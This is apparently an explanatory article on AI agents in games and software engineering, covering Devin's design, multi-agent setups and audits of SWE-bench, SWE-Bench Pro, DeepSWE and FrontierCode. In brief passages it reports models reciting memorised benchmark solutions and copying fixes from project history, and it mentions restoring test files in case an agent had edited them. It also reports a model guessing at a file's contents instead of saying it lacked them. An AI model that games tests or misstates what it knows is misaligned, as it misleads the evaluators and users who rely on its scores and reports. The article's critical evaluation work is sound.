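An early test shows why he rejects them. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a scaffold that people had written by hand for a game they knew, but 0% with the same scaffold on an unfamiliar game.

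Scaffolds that help an agent investigate a game without telling it what to do seem to transfer better. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes agents that write a program to model each game's rules and attach a prediction to every batch of actions, so that each batch is also an experiment. These programs predict what the game will do, unlike Voyager's, which carried out actions in its world. In one game, an agent used twenty recorded frames to check a stored plan of 42 actions while carrying it out, and went on to complete all six levels. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85.1% on the 25 public games with this scaffold and 13.3% without it.

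Developers can study the public games in advance, so the 85.1% score may overstate the system's ability. Several entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* use the same games, and one scores 100%. The competition is a harder test because its games are private. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. A purpose-built system can therefore cope with games that its developers have never seen.

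### Failures that have faded and failures that remain

Loops were the most visible failure of the early runs, and weak models still get stuck in them. Jev walked into the same closed entrance 53 times and crossed one ladder 124 times in ten minutes. The strongest models now waste few moves. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline is the median player who finished the level, which is easier to beat than the baseline The Decoder reported at the launch, the second-best of ten players.

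False beliefs lasted longer. Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 would make a guess and then act on it for hours, and that earlier models would have continued more or less forever. Summaries can make this worse, because once a scaffold has replaced a hundred turns with a few paragraphs, the model may have no other record against which to check a mistake in them. Gemini's critic was one remedy, but it was the same model reading the same prompt, so it could easily share the mistake.

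Testing beliefs against the game is a better remedy, and the newest models sometimes do it without being told to. In one maze game, GPT-6 Astra used a scaffold that let it run code, and it wrote separate programs to handle navigation, combat and moving guards. It then wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

Agents have improved less at keeping track of their goals and plans than the headline scores suggest. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens, but GPT-6.2 Astra's score still drops by 30 points, and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48, when the model has only its own notes to rely on. Models are evidently not yet good at deciding what they will need to remember. The reasoning setting also affects scores in odd ways. Under the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with a little.

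### Does skill in games carry over to work?

Those who think Pokémon is a useful test of agents point to the length of the task. Most older benchmarks score a model's answers to single questions. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University told Mint that Pokémon instead tracks a model's decisions and progress towards a goal over a long period, which is closer to what people now want from agents. Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents, returns to the game with each major new model to see how it behaves. The timing of improvements gives this view some support, since the models that stopped getting stuck in mazes are also much better at long software tasks.

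However, that is a correlation between two things that have both improved with time, and there are reasons to expect the skill to carry over only in part. One is that companies can train for a type of game. Claude Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and it scored 30.2%, up from a previous record of 7.8%. It improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his benchmark cannot identify what Anthropic used.

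Games are also more clearly defined than work. ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Games let an agent try again after a mistake, too. Jev lost to the Champion, then fought the four preceding opponents again and beat him later that day, and the run still counts as a success. The game results are good evidence that agents can now pursue a goal through thousands of steps, but much weaker evidence about how often they will do so without a serious error.

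## How do Devin and other software engineering agents work?

Devin is a coding agent that works on its own computer in the cloud. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and Devin works on it alone and returns a pull request. Cognition, a San Francisco start-up, announced it in March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described a sandbox with the tools a human developer uses: a shell (a command line), a code editor and a web browser. Devin could report its progress and take feedback as it worked. It scored 13.86% on SWE-bench, far above the previous record.

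One of Wu's examples from that benchmark was a bug in the logarithm calculations of SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Devin set up the software on its machine, reproduced the bug, wrote a fix and tested it. This is the same loop as in the online-shop example, except that Devin also sets up the computer, and the user can do something else in the meantime. Devin had a waiting list until December 2024, when Cognition opened it to all engineering teams at prices starting from $500 a month.

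### From request to merge

Cognition (2026) describes how its own engineers use Devin. In one example, customers have seen the word "undefined" on their billing page since Friday's release. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Someone mentions Devin in a chat message or on the bug report. Devin searches the repository and plans its approach.
2. Devin reads the error logs from a monitoring service and queries a read-only copy of the database to check the customers' data.
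3. It goes through the history of changes to find the one that broke the page.
4. It writes a fix, along with a regression test, which will fail if the same bug ever comes back.
5. It can start the application, click through it in a browser and record a video of the result.
6. It opens a pull request. A separate agent, Devin Review, looks for bugs in the change, and Devin fixes what the reviewer and the project's automatic checks find.
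7. An engineer reviews the pull request and decides whether to merge it.

Cognition added steps 5 and 6 because agents were producing code faster than people could check it. Before Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* (2026), users copied comments by hand from the reviewing agent to the coding agent. The video gives the engineer better evidence than the agent's closing message. But Devin chooses what to click on, so the video can miss a fault that Devin didn't test for.

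Devin is suited to a fairly narrow range of work. In a 2025 review of its performance, Cognition recommended tasks that have clear requirements and checkable results and would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Since May 2025, Devin has also shown a green, yellow or red marker, which Cognition says indicates Devin's confidence that it can complete a task.

### What outsiders know about Devin

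Devin is proprietary, so outsiders cannot read its prompts or the program that runs its loop. Wu did not name the underlying model when announcing Devin. Most of what is publicly known about its internals comes from remarks in Cognition's blog posts.

Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan writes in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that many models in 2024 were bad at writing edits in the format a program needs. Devin therefore had a large model describe each change in words and a small model rewrite the whole file. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description, and by 2025 one model usually did both jobs. Cognition has also trained a small model to compress an agent's history into its key events and decisions, much like the compaction in Codex.

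Later in 2025, Cognition rebuilt Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Exame's *Devin já escreve mais de 90% do código interno da Cognition* (2026) reported that by May 2026 Devin combined Cognition's own technology with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cognition has not published the full list of models or the rules for choosing among them. The Devin tested one month may therefore be a different system from the one sold the next, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of a result is due to the scaffold. The effect of each design choice is easier to see in open systems.

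### SWE-agent and commands made for a model

SWE-agent, from Princeton University, appeared two months after Devin. Its developers, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), reasoned that the command line suits people better than language models, because it makes editing a few lines awkward and often prints nothing when an edit goes wrong. They wrote a small set of commands for the model to use instead and called the result an agent-computer interface.

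If a search finds more than 50 matches, the search command asks the model to be more specific instead of listing them. The file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time. The edit command replaces a range of those lines and displays the new version. Before saving an edit, the scaffold runs a linter, a program that finds basic errors in code. If the edit contains a serious error, such as a missing bracket, the scaffold discards the edit, shows the model the error and asks it to try again. To keep the prompt short, the scaffold reduces every observation except the last five to a single line.

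With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench. The previous best was 3.8%, from a system that retrieved some files and wrote a fix in a single step. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler bug fixes, SWE-agent solved 18.0%, compared with 11.0% for the same model with only a command line.

SWE-agent's interface gave it an advantage of 7 percentage points over a command-line agent when both had a worked example in their prompts, and 9 points when neither did. Yang and colleagues report a larger advantage of 10.7 points, but they compared a version of SWE-agent that had the example to a command-line agent that did not.

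They also removed parts of the interface one at a time. Without the edit command, the score fell from 18.0% to 10.3%, and without the linter it fell to 15.0%. The second drop is only nine tasks, so it could be chance. The trajectories are stronger evidence for the linter than the score is. More than half of all runs included a failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure that fell to 57.2%.

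Surprisingly, SWE-agent did worse with one search tool than with none. Yang and colleagues tried a tool that showed one match at a time, as ordinary code editors do. The agent solved 12.0% of tasks with this tool and 15.7% with no special search commands. It tended to look at every match in turn, which used up its budget or its context window.

Special commands now seem to matter much less, since a bare command line did about as well as the other scaffolds in the large 2026 coding experiment.

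### OpenHands, Agentless and the need for a loop

OpenHands moved furthest from SWE-agent's short list of commands. It began in 2024 as OpenDevin, an open-source alternative to Devin. Its main agent, CodeAct, acts by writing shell commands or Python, which the scaffold runs in a sandbox. It can therefore do anything a program can do, and the designers don't have to predict which commands it will need.

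In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a model needs this freedom. They argued that the models of the time easily made mistakes when they chose their own actions, and that one wrong step could spoil everything after it. Their system, also called Agentless, is therefore a workflow with three phases, not an agent.

- **Finding the place to edit.** The model reads the issue and a list of the repository's files, and names the most suspicious ones. A search by embeddings suggests others, and the program keeps three. The model then sees an outline of those files, chooses the relevant functions, reads them in full and picks the lines to change.
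- **Writing the fix.** The program repeats the last choice four times and asks for ten fixes for each set of lines, which makes 40 candidates.
- **Choosing a fix.** The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. The program runs the most common of these along with the project's existing tests, drops the candidates that do worst, and submits the fix that appears most often among the rest.

Xia and colleagues compared Agentless with 26 agents on SWE-bench Lite. These are some of the open systems in their comparison:

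| System | Model | Issues solved, of 300 | Average cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 54 (18.0%) | $2.51 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 (23.0%) | $1.62 |
| OpenHands (CodeAct) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 (26.7%) | $1.14 |
| Moatless | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 (26.7%) | $0.17 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 92 (30.7%) | – |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 96 (32.0%) | $0.70 |

Agentless, which follows a fixed order of steps, solved more issues than any other open system, including agents, and OpenAI used it to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1. However, it solved only four more issues than AutoCodeRover-v2, an agent using the same model, and several commercial agents did better, with the best solving 43%. Agentless also wrote 40 fixes for each issue and chose one by vote, so some of its success may come from the number of attempts rather than the fixed order of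 steps.

The vote probably mattered because the tests were poor. The model produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of those tests passed with the project's own correct fix in place.

The comparison shows that in 2024, letting agents choose their own actions helped little on short bug fixes. It is much weaker evidence about longer work. Agentless would be no use on the billing-page bug, where finding the cause might require checking a log, a database or a fourth file. Developers have since trained models to use tools over many steps, and Devin, Claude Code and Codex all let the model choose its actions in a loop.

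### Several models on one task

Cognition's own reason for giving up some of the simplicity of one model in one loop is cost, since the strongest models are expensive and much of a coding task is routine. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes its first attempt to reduce that cost. SWE-1.5, a cheap, fast model that Cognition had trained for software work, did the task and could consult Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it got stuck. Cognition called the stronger model a "smart friend".

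The scheme did not work well, because SWE-1.5 was bad at identifying when it needed help and what to ask. Cognition got better results when it steered the cheap model to send its whole history with a broad question, such as what to do next. The stronger model also needed to report when it lacked information. If the cheap model had never opened an important file, the stronger one tended to guess at its contents instead of telling the cheap model to read it. Pairing Claude with GPT worked better, because both were strong and each could take the work it did best.

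Devin Fusion, which Cognition introduced in June 2026, instead uses the strong model as the lead agent. As AI Engineer's *AI software engineering agents* explains, the lead plans the work and reviews the changes, while a cheaper agent writes the code and runs the tests. The two agents have separate histories and exchange instructions, results and comments, and the lead can take over if the work is harder than expected. Fusion can also change models partway through a session, according to ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* (2026).

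Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) has the best figures for how much money this saves. On FrontierCode, a benchmark of whether code is good enough to merge, Fusion scored 63.2 at $1.43 a task, while Claude Fable 5.1 working alone scored 63.6 at $2.68. Fusion cost 47% less for almost the same score, but Cognition designed the benchmark, ran the test and sells the product. Its other estimates of the saving range from 35% to "up to 60%".

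According to the same post, Fable 5.1 writes about 21,000 tokens on a typical task but rereads about 3 million, because the scaffold sends the conversation back to the model in every cycle. Anthropic charges less for this repeated text, which its computers can keep partly processed in a cache. The average task costs $2.68 at Fable 5.1's cache price and would cost $4.99 at the standard cache price.

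Cognition's own models started well behind but have improved quickly. In July 2026, SWE-1.7 scored 54.6 on FrontierCode, compared with 64.9 for Claude Fable 5, according to Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*. SWE-2 followed in September, and LLM Reference (2026) reports that Cognition made it by further training Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on software tasks. Exame's *Vale a pena usar o Devin?* (2026) calls SWE-2 Devin's main engine, whereas AI Engineer gives it as an example of the cheaper agent in Fusion. Both could be right if SWE-2 writes most of the code and a stronger model makes the decisions, but Cognition has not published enough information to confirm this.

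### From one Devin to Devin Bots

In March 2026, Devin became able to manage copies of itself (Cognition, *Devin can now Manage Devins*, 2026). The main Devin divides a large task and gives each part to another Devin, which works in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). The main Devin can correct, pause or stop the others, and read their full trajectories to see where they got stuck. It then resolves any conflicts between their changes and combines the results. Cognition says it chose this design because an agent with too much in its prompt does each part of the work less well.

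Devin Bots, which Cognition launched in November 2026, stay on after a task is done, unlike a managed team. Cognition defines a Bot as an "always-on" Devin with its own identity, memory and permissions. The user gives it a goal instead of a task. The Bot divides up the work, runs several Devin sessions in parallel and keeps each one going until its pull request is ready to merge.

*Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026) gives the example of someone asking a Bot for an Android version of an iPhone app. The Bot would assign the parts to Devin agents, then update the Android app whenever the iPhone version changed. Cognition built its own Android app this way. According to AI Engineer, the Bot filed tickets, gave each one to a Devin session and merged the changes that passed automatic checks and code review.

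A Bot can work for days or weeks. It joins the team's Slack as a member and contacts people when it gets stuck or needs a decision. It picks different models for planning, design and routine code, and can have its own budget. Teams can decide which changes need a person's approval.

Memory makes a Bot more useful than a series of separate sessions, but it also means that a mistake can cause harm for longer. The scaffold revises the Bot's stored notes every night. If the Bot misunderstands a team's convention and records the mistake, every later session that reads the note may repeat it.

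### Should agents work in teams?

Devin Bots may seem at odds with the 2025 essay by Cognition's Yan, which is the best-known argument against teams of agents. In Yan's example, a main agent has to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misinterprets its task and builds something like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves wrongly. The main agent then has to combine two parts that do not fit.

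On a real project, the meaning of a request depends on earlier conversation and on what the agent has already found, so Yan recommended sharing full trajectories with both subagents, not just the original request. But agents working at the same time still can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may each be fine but have different visual styles. Every edit involves small decisions that nobody wrote down, such as how to name things or handle an unusual input, and two agents will often make them differently. People can resolve such conflicts by talking, but Yan thought the agents of 2025 could not do so reliably. Yan advised using one agent that works through the task in order, and compressing its history when it gets too long. Yan still held this view in September 2025, in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025).

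The day after Yan's essay, Anthropic described a research system that did use a team of agents. The lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and its subagents on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal test, the team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone, according to passages quoted on a forum run by the software company Arize. Anthropic also found that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many. If the test followed the same pattern, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, and some of its advantage may have come from reading more rather than from dividing the work.

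The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Research agents mainly read, so they waste some money if two of them read the same page. Coding agents can break the program by making incompatible changes. In June 2025, Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, used subagents only to answer questions, and never while the main agent was working.

By April 2026, Yan had partly changed position, and now thinks that several agents can usefully contribute to a task as long as only one of them writes the code. The best example is Devin Review, which finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, about 58% of them severe. Yan does not say how often it raises false alarms, so these numbers do not show how much of an engineer's time it saves.

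Devin Review works best when it has no information about how the code was written. This seems to contradict the 2025 advice to share everything, but I think the two are consistent because a reviewer has a different job. Two agents writing parts of the same program need the same information so that their choices match. A reviewer has to question those choices, so it helps to see only the code and not the reasoning behind it. The much shorter prompt also helps the model notice details. Gemini's critic in the Pokémon run did not start with a fresh context in this way.

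Agents that manage other agents have been harder to get right. Yan reports that a managing agent tends to give overly detailed instructions when it has little context about the code, and to write them as if its subagents had the same context it has. Subagents also do not share discoveries that affect the others unless designers work to make this happen. Yan calls looser arrangements, in which many agents negotiate with each other, mostly a distraction. Large teams of agents have produced a web browser and a C compiler, but Yan points out that such projects have a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

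Cognition's product does not strictly follow the one-writer rule either, because managed Devins change code in parallel. Cognition suggests using them for tasks that split into separate parts, such as testing each page of an application or replacing one icon set with another in independent batches. One agent's choices hardly affect another's work in these tasks, whereas the bird and the background have to match. How much the parts depend on each other therefore seems to matter more than how many agents are writing. The evidence for this is thin, consisting mostly of two companies' experience with their own systems.

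### Devin, Claude Code and Codex

Devin originally differed from its rivals mainly in where it ran. Claude Code and Codex became popular as programs that developers start in a terminal on their own computers, while Devin ran in the cloud and kept working after the developer closed the laptop. All three products now have local and cloud versions. Real Python's *Devin* describes a local version of Devin that uses the developer's files, shell and credentials, and can hand a task to the cloud version to finish.

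They also differ in when they involve the user. In an April 2026 test, Journal du Net's *Devin, l'IA de code qui remplace (presque) totalement les développeurs* found that people were involved only at the start and end of a Devin task, whereas Claude Code needed some feedback along the way. Claude Code normally asks before it edits a file or runs a command, although users can switch off most of these requests. Codex can ask for permission when a command needs to go beyond its sandbox. Devin can ask for approval before it uses a connected outside tool, and the user can allow that tool for the session or permanently.

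OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet, both from 2026, are always-on agents that work with Codex and Claude Code. Dots can also run teams of coding agents.

The systems an agent can access depend on the machine it runs on and the accounts connected to it. A local agent may have access to everything its user does, including passwords and keys stored on the laptop, unless a sandbox or permission setting prevents it. Wu told Fortune that Cognition runs Bots on separate cloud computers partly to keep them away from those keys. But a separate computer does not protect the systems that a company connects to it. In the billing-page example, Devin could not damage customer records because Cognition had given it read-only access to the database. With write access, it could have changed them from the cloud as easily as from a laptop.

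## What does a score on real software issues measure?

Cognition introduced Devin with a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, and for the next two years most companies that released a coding model reported a score on that benchmark or one of its successors. The score is the share of old bug reports and feature requests that a system resolves well enough to pass hidden tests. It reflects programming ability, but it also depends on how good the tests are and whether the answers were already available to the model.

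### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Its creators build and score a task roughly as follows:

1. They find an issue that a developer has already fixed. The developer's pull request must include at least one test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.
2. They separate the tests in the pull request from the code changes, which become the reference solution, and hide both.
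3. The system receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix.
4. The system writes a change to the code.
5. A program applies the change, adds the hidden tests and runs them. The fail-to-pass tests check that the problem has gone. The regression tests, which passed before the fix, check that nothing else has broken.
6. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

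In the online-shop example, a fail-to-pass test would check that delivery is free on an order of exactly £50, and a regression test would check that delivery still costs £4 on an order of £49. An agent that made delivery free on every order would pass the first test and fail the second. No person reads the code, so scoring takes little work and is repeatable, but any fault in the tests directly affects the score.

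### Devin's result

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes a test of Devin on 570 of the tasks, chosen at random. Devin received only the issue and the repository, and had 45 minutes for each task. Cognition deleted all later changes from the repository's history so that Devin could not look up the fix, and it restored the test files after each run in case Devin had edited them.

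Devin solved 79 of the 570 issues, or 13.86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 17%. SWE-agent scored 12.47% two months later, which is inside that range, so the two results do not show which system was better.

Cognition compared Devin's score with a previous best of 1.96%, set by Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Claude 2 wrote each fix from files that a search program chose for their resemblance to the issue. When it was given the exact files to edit, it solved 4.80% of the issues. Cognition notes that neither figure is strictly comparable with Devin's, since Devin could explore the whole repository and run code. The sevenfold gap between Devin's score and the 1.96% therefore combines the effects of the model, the tools and the extra time.

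One of Devin's successes shows why running code helped. An issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, included a suggested line of code that used a variable not yet defined at that point in the program. Devin added the line as suggested, then ran the tests, saw the errors and corrected its mistake, which Claude 2 had no chance to do.

One issue asked for a new option on all of scikit-learn's sample datasets. Devin added it to several but missed two, so the hidden tests failed and it scored zero, the same as an agent that had done nothing. This rule is reasonable because a half-finished feature isn't ready to merge, but the score doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

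Cognition also gave Devin the hidden tests for 100 of the tasks, and Devin's success rate rose to 23% (95% interval about 16% to 32%). Devin still failed more than three-quarters of the tasks when it knew exactly what the tests required, so most of its failures probably had little to do with unclear requirements. But a few tasks were impossible without the tests. One, from the web framework Django, required an error message whose exact wording did not appear in the issue. Cognition concluded in 2024 that nobody could get a perfect score on SWE-bench without seeing the tests.

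### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of coding ability. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the models or in the benchmark.

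For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly of two kinds:

- **Narrow tests** (35.5%) insist on one way of writing the solution. One issue asked pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read a certain kind of annotation. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned. A correct solution that used any other name failed.
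- **Wide tests** (18.8%) check for work that the task did not ask for. One pull request for SymPy, the algebra library, fixed three separate issues. The benchmark's task described only one of them, but its tests covered all three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard problems OpenAI audited, so it represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Those are less likely to have impossible tests, since o3 solved them consistently, but some may have tests that are too easy to pass.

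If the 82 faulty problems were close to impossible, an honest attempt at the benchmark should rarely score much above 84%. Yet by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0%, according to figures that R&D World (2026) took from Anthropic's documentation. That score means it failed only 25 problems, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. A good programmer might guess some of the unstated requirements from the style of the surrounding code, but guessing seems unlikely to explain all 57.

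The other explanation is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. The tasks come from popular public projects, and Cognition acknowledged in 2024 that the models behind Devin must have trained on those projects. OpenAI first noticed signs of memorisation in its GPT-5.2 model, which solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

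OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix after seeing a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task and its solution given only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks.

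The audit is convincing evidence that all three models had memorised some of the answers. It is less informative about how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI did not publish the number of memorised tasks for each model.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 1,865 problems from 41 repositories and say that some of the problems would take a professional several days. They tried to limit contamination by keeping most of the repositories out of public view, with 12 in a held-out set and 18 belonging to start-ups that gave Scale AI access to their private code. The 11 repositories in the public set supply 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench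 Pro*.

When the benchmark came out, the best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the tasks. Eight months later the top score on the public set was 80.3%. Better scaffolds may account for a little of this rise, since Deng and colleagues ran every model with the same scaffold and companies have since used their own.

OpenAI audited the public set too, and published the results in July 2026 as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had two separate reviews of those 286:

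- **Agents with a human judge.** Several AI agents based on Codex investigated each task independently. They could run the tests and search the repository for conventions that might make a vague instruction clear. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, and counted 200 tasks as broken, which is 27.4% of the 731.
- **Engineers.** Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the task itself before they saw the filter's analysis, and referred disagreements for further review. They counted 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

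OpenAI's estimate of "about 30%" lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so neither result would include any faults in them. But the engineers knew they were reviewing suspicious tasks, which may have made them stricter.

Some of the faults make a task too hard. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Other faults make a task too easy, because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents judged it to be the main problem in 4.1%.

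Without those easy tasks, the two estimates fall to about 25% and 23%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the full set on the forum LessWrong, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which fits reasonably well with these estimates. Here too, the top score of 80.3% is higher than it should be, because a model could hardly reach it legitimately if nearly a quarter of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

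The benchmark's prompt also affected how agents worked. Shi (2026), an engineer at the data company Datacurve, reports in the talk *DeepSWE* that the standard SWE-Bench Pro prompt says someone else has taken care of the tests and the agent need not write any. Shi found that this discouraged even strong models from checking their own work, so the scores may understate how well the same agents would do under ordinary instructions.

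### Did OpenAI have a reason to retire it?

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro when its models were scoring well below Anthropic's, so it stood to gain if people stopped using the benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported in June that GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 80% for Fable 5.

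The change of benchmark did help OpenAI. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a widely used index of coding agents. In June the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro in that index with DeepSWE, a new benchmark from Datacurve. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 still came first, with 77.

However, others also found problems with SWE-Bench Pro. Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark weeks before OpenAI published its audit, because some models were copying the fix from the project's history. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve had also reported wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve had a rival benchmark to promote, but the LessWrong audit reached a similar conclusion. OpenAI had also criticised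 its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, five months earlier.

Self-interest may still have influenced when OpenAI chose to look for faults. The best way to find out whether the faults hurt GPT-5.5 more than Claude would be to compare the two on the sound tasks alone. But Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can make this comparison.

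Under Ganhotra's rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", anyone who publishes a score should also publish what reviewers found, which requirements the tests assume, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic already mention memorisation in footnotes to their results, but they still report the headline scores.

### What developers use in late 2026

The newer benchmarks use tasks that people have written or reworked for the purpose. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, all written from scratch, so there is no published fix for a model to memorise or find. They cover 91 repositories in five languages. In one task, described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the model has to extend ABS, a small programming language, so that it can take every second or third item from a list. DeepSWE's prompts are about half as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but its reference solutions are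 about five times as long.

Each DeepSWE task has its own hand-written tests, which check what the program does rather than how it is written. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model works without internet access in the same simple scaffold and attempts the full set four times. Shi's team also read the trajectories and found that in about two-thirds of the Claude runs they examined, the agent left out part of a multi-part request, a failure that can't be seen from the scores alone. Shi acknowledges that the benchmark has too little bug-hunting and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), although engineers spend much of their time on both.

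In October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped DeepSWE from its index after four months and replaced it with FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark of whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. Passing tests is not enough to show that they would. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

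More than 20 maintainers of well-known projects wrote the tasks in FrontierCode, each spending over 40 hours on every task they wrote. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of criteria for each task. Blocking criteria cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change, and an attempt that fails any of them scores zero. Other criteria cover qualities such as readability. An attempt that meets every blocking criterion scores between 70% and 100%, depending on how many of the others it meets.

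To grade a solution, a program runs ordinary tests, and a language model can adjust them so that they aren't too narrow to accept a correct solution with different function names. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there does not detect the bug. It then checks that the agent made no unnecessary changes, and a language model judges the quality of the code.

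In an example from Lu and colleagues, an agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but if somebody later changed where the new function sends warnings, the first line would go to a different place from the rest. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion, so the attempt scored zero.

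This looks a little like the fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench, since the prompt does not mention multi-line warnings. But a careful engineer could infer this requirement from the request and the existing code, which was impossible with the name `get_annotation`. FrontierCode deliberately tests for unstated requirements because people who use coding agents rarely write everything down. Its scores therefore depend on the maintainers' judgement of what an agent should infer.

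The current version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria than the previous one. Scores fell from 54.6% to 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 50.0% to 23.9% for Cognition's own SWE-2.

Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition reportedly developed SWE-2, fell by almost the same amount as SWE-2, from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2 kept its lead of about six points over Kimi K3, which suggests that its extra training was not specific to the old tasks.

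Cognition still has an obvious interest in a benchmark that it owns, and outsiders cannot inspect the tasks, which it keeps private to avoid contamination. Artificial Analysis provides some independent control by running the same 132 tasks itself, three times each, with a judge model from OpenAI, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Cognition's competitors have accepted the benchmark too. Anthropic reports scores on it, and so does OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

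Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 much longer tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language. Agents can work on each task for up to 20 hours and earn partial credit.

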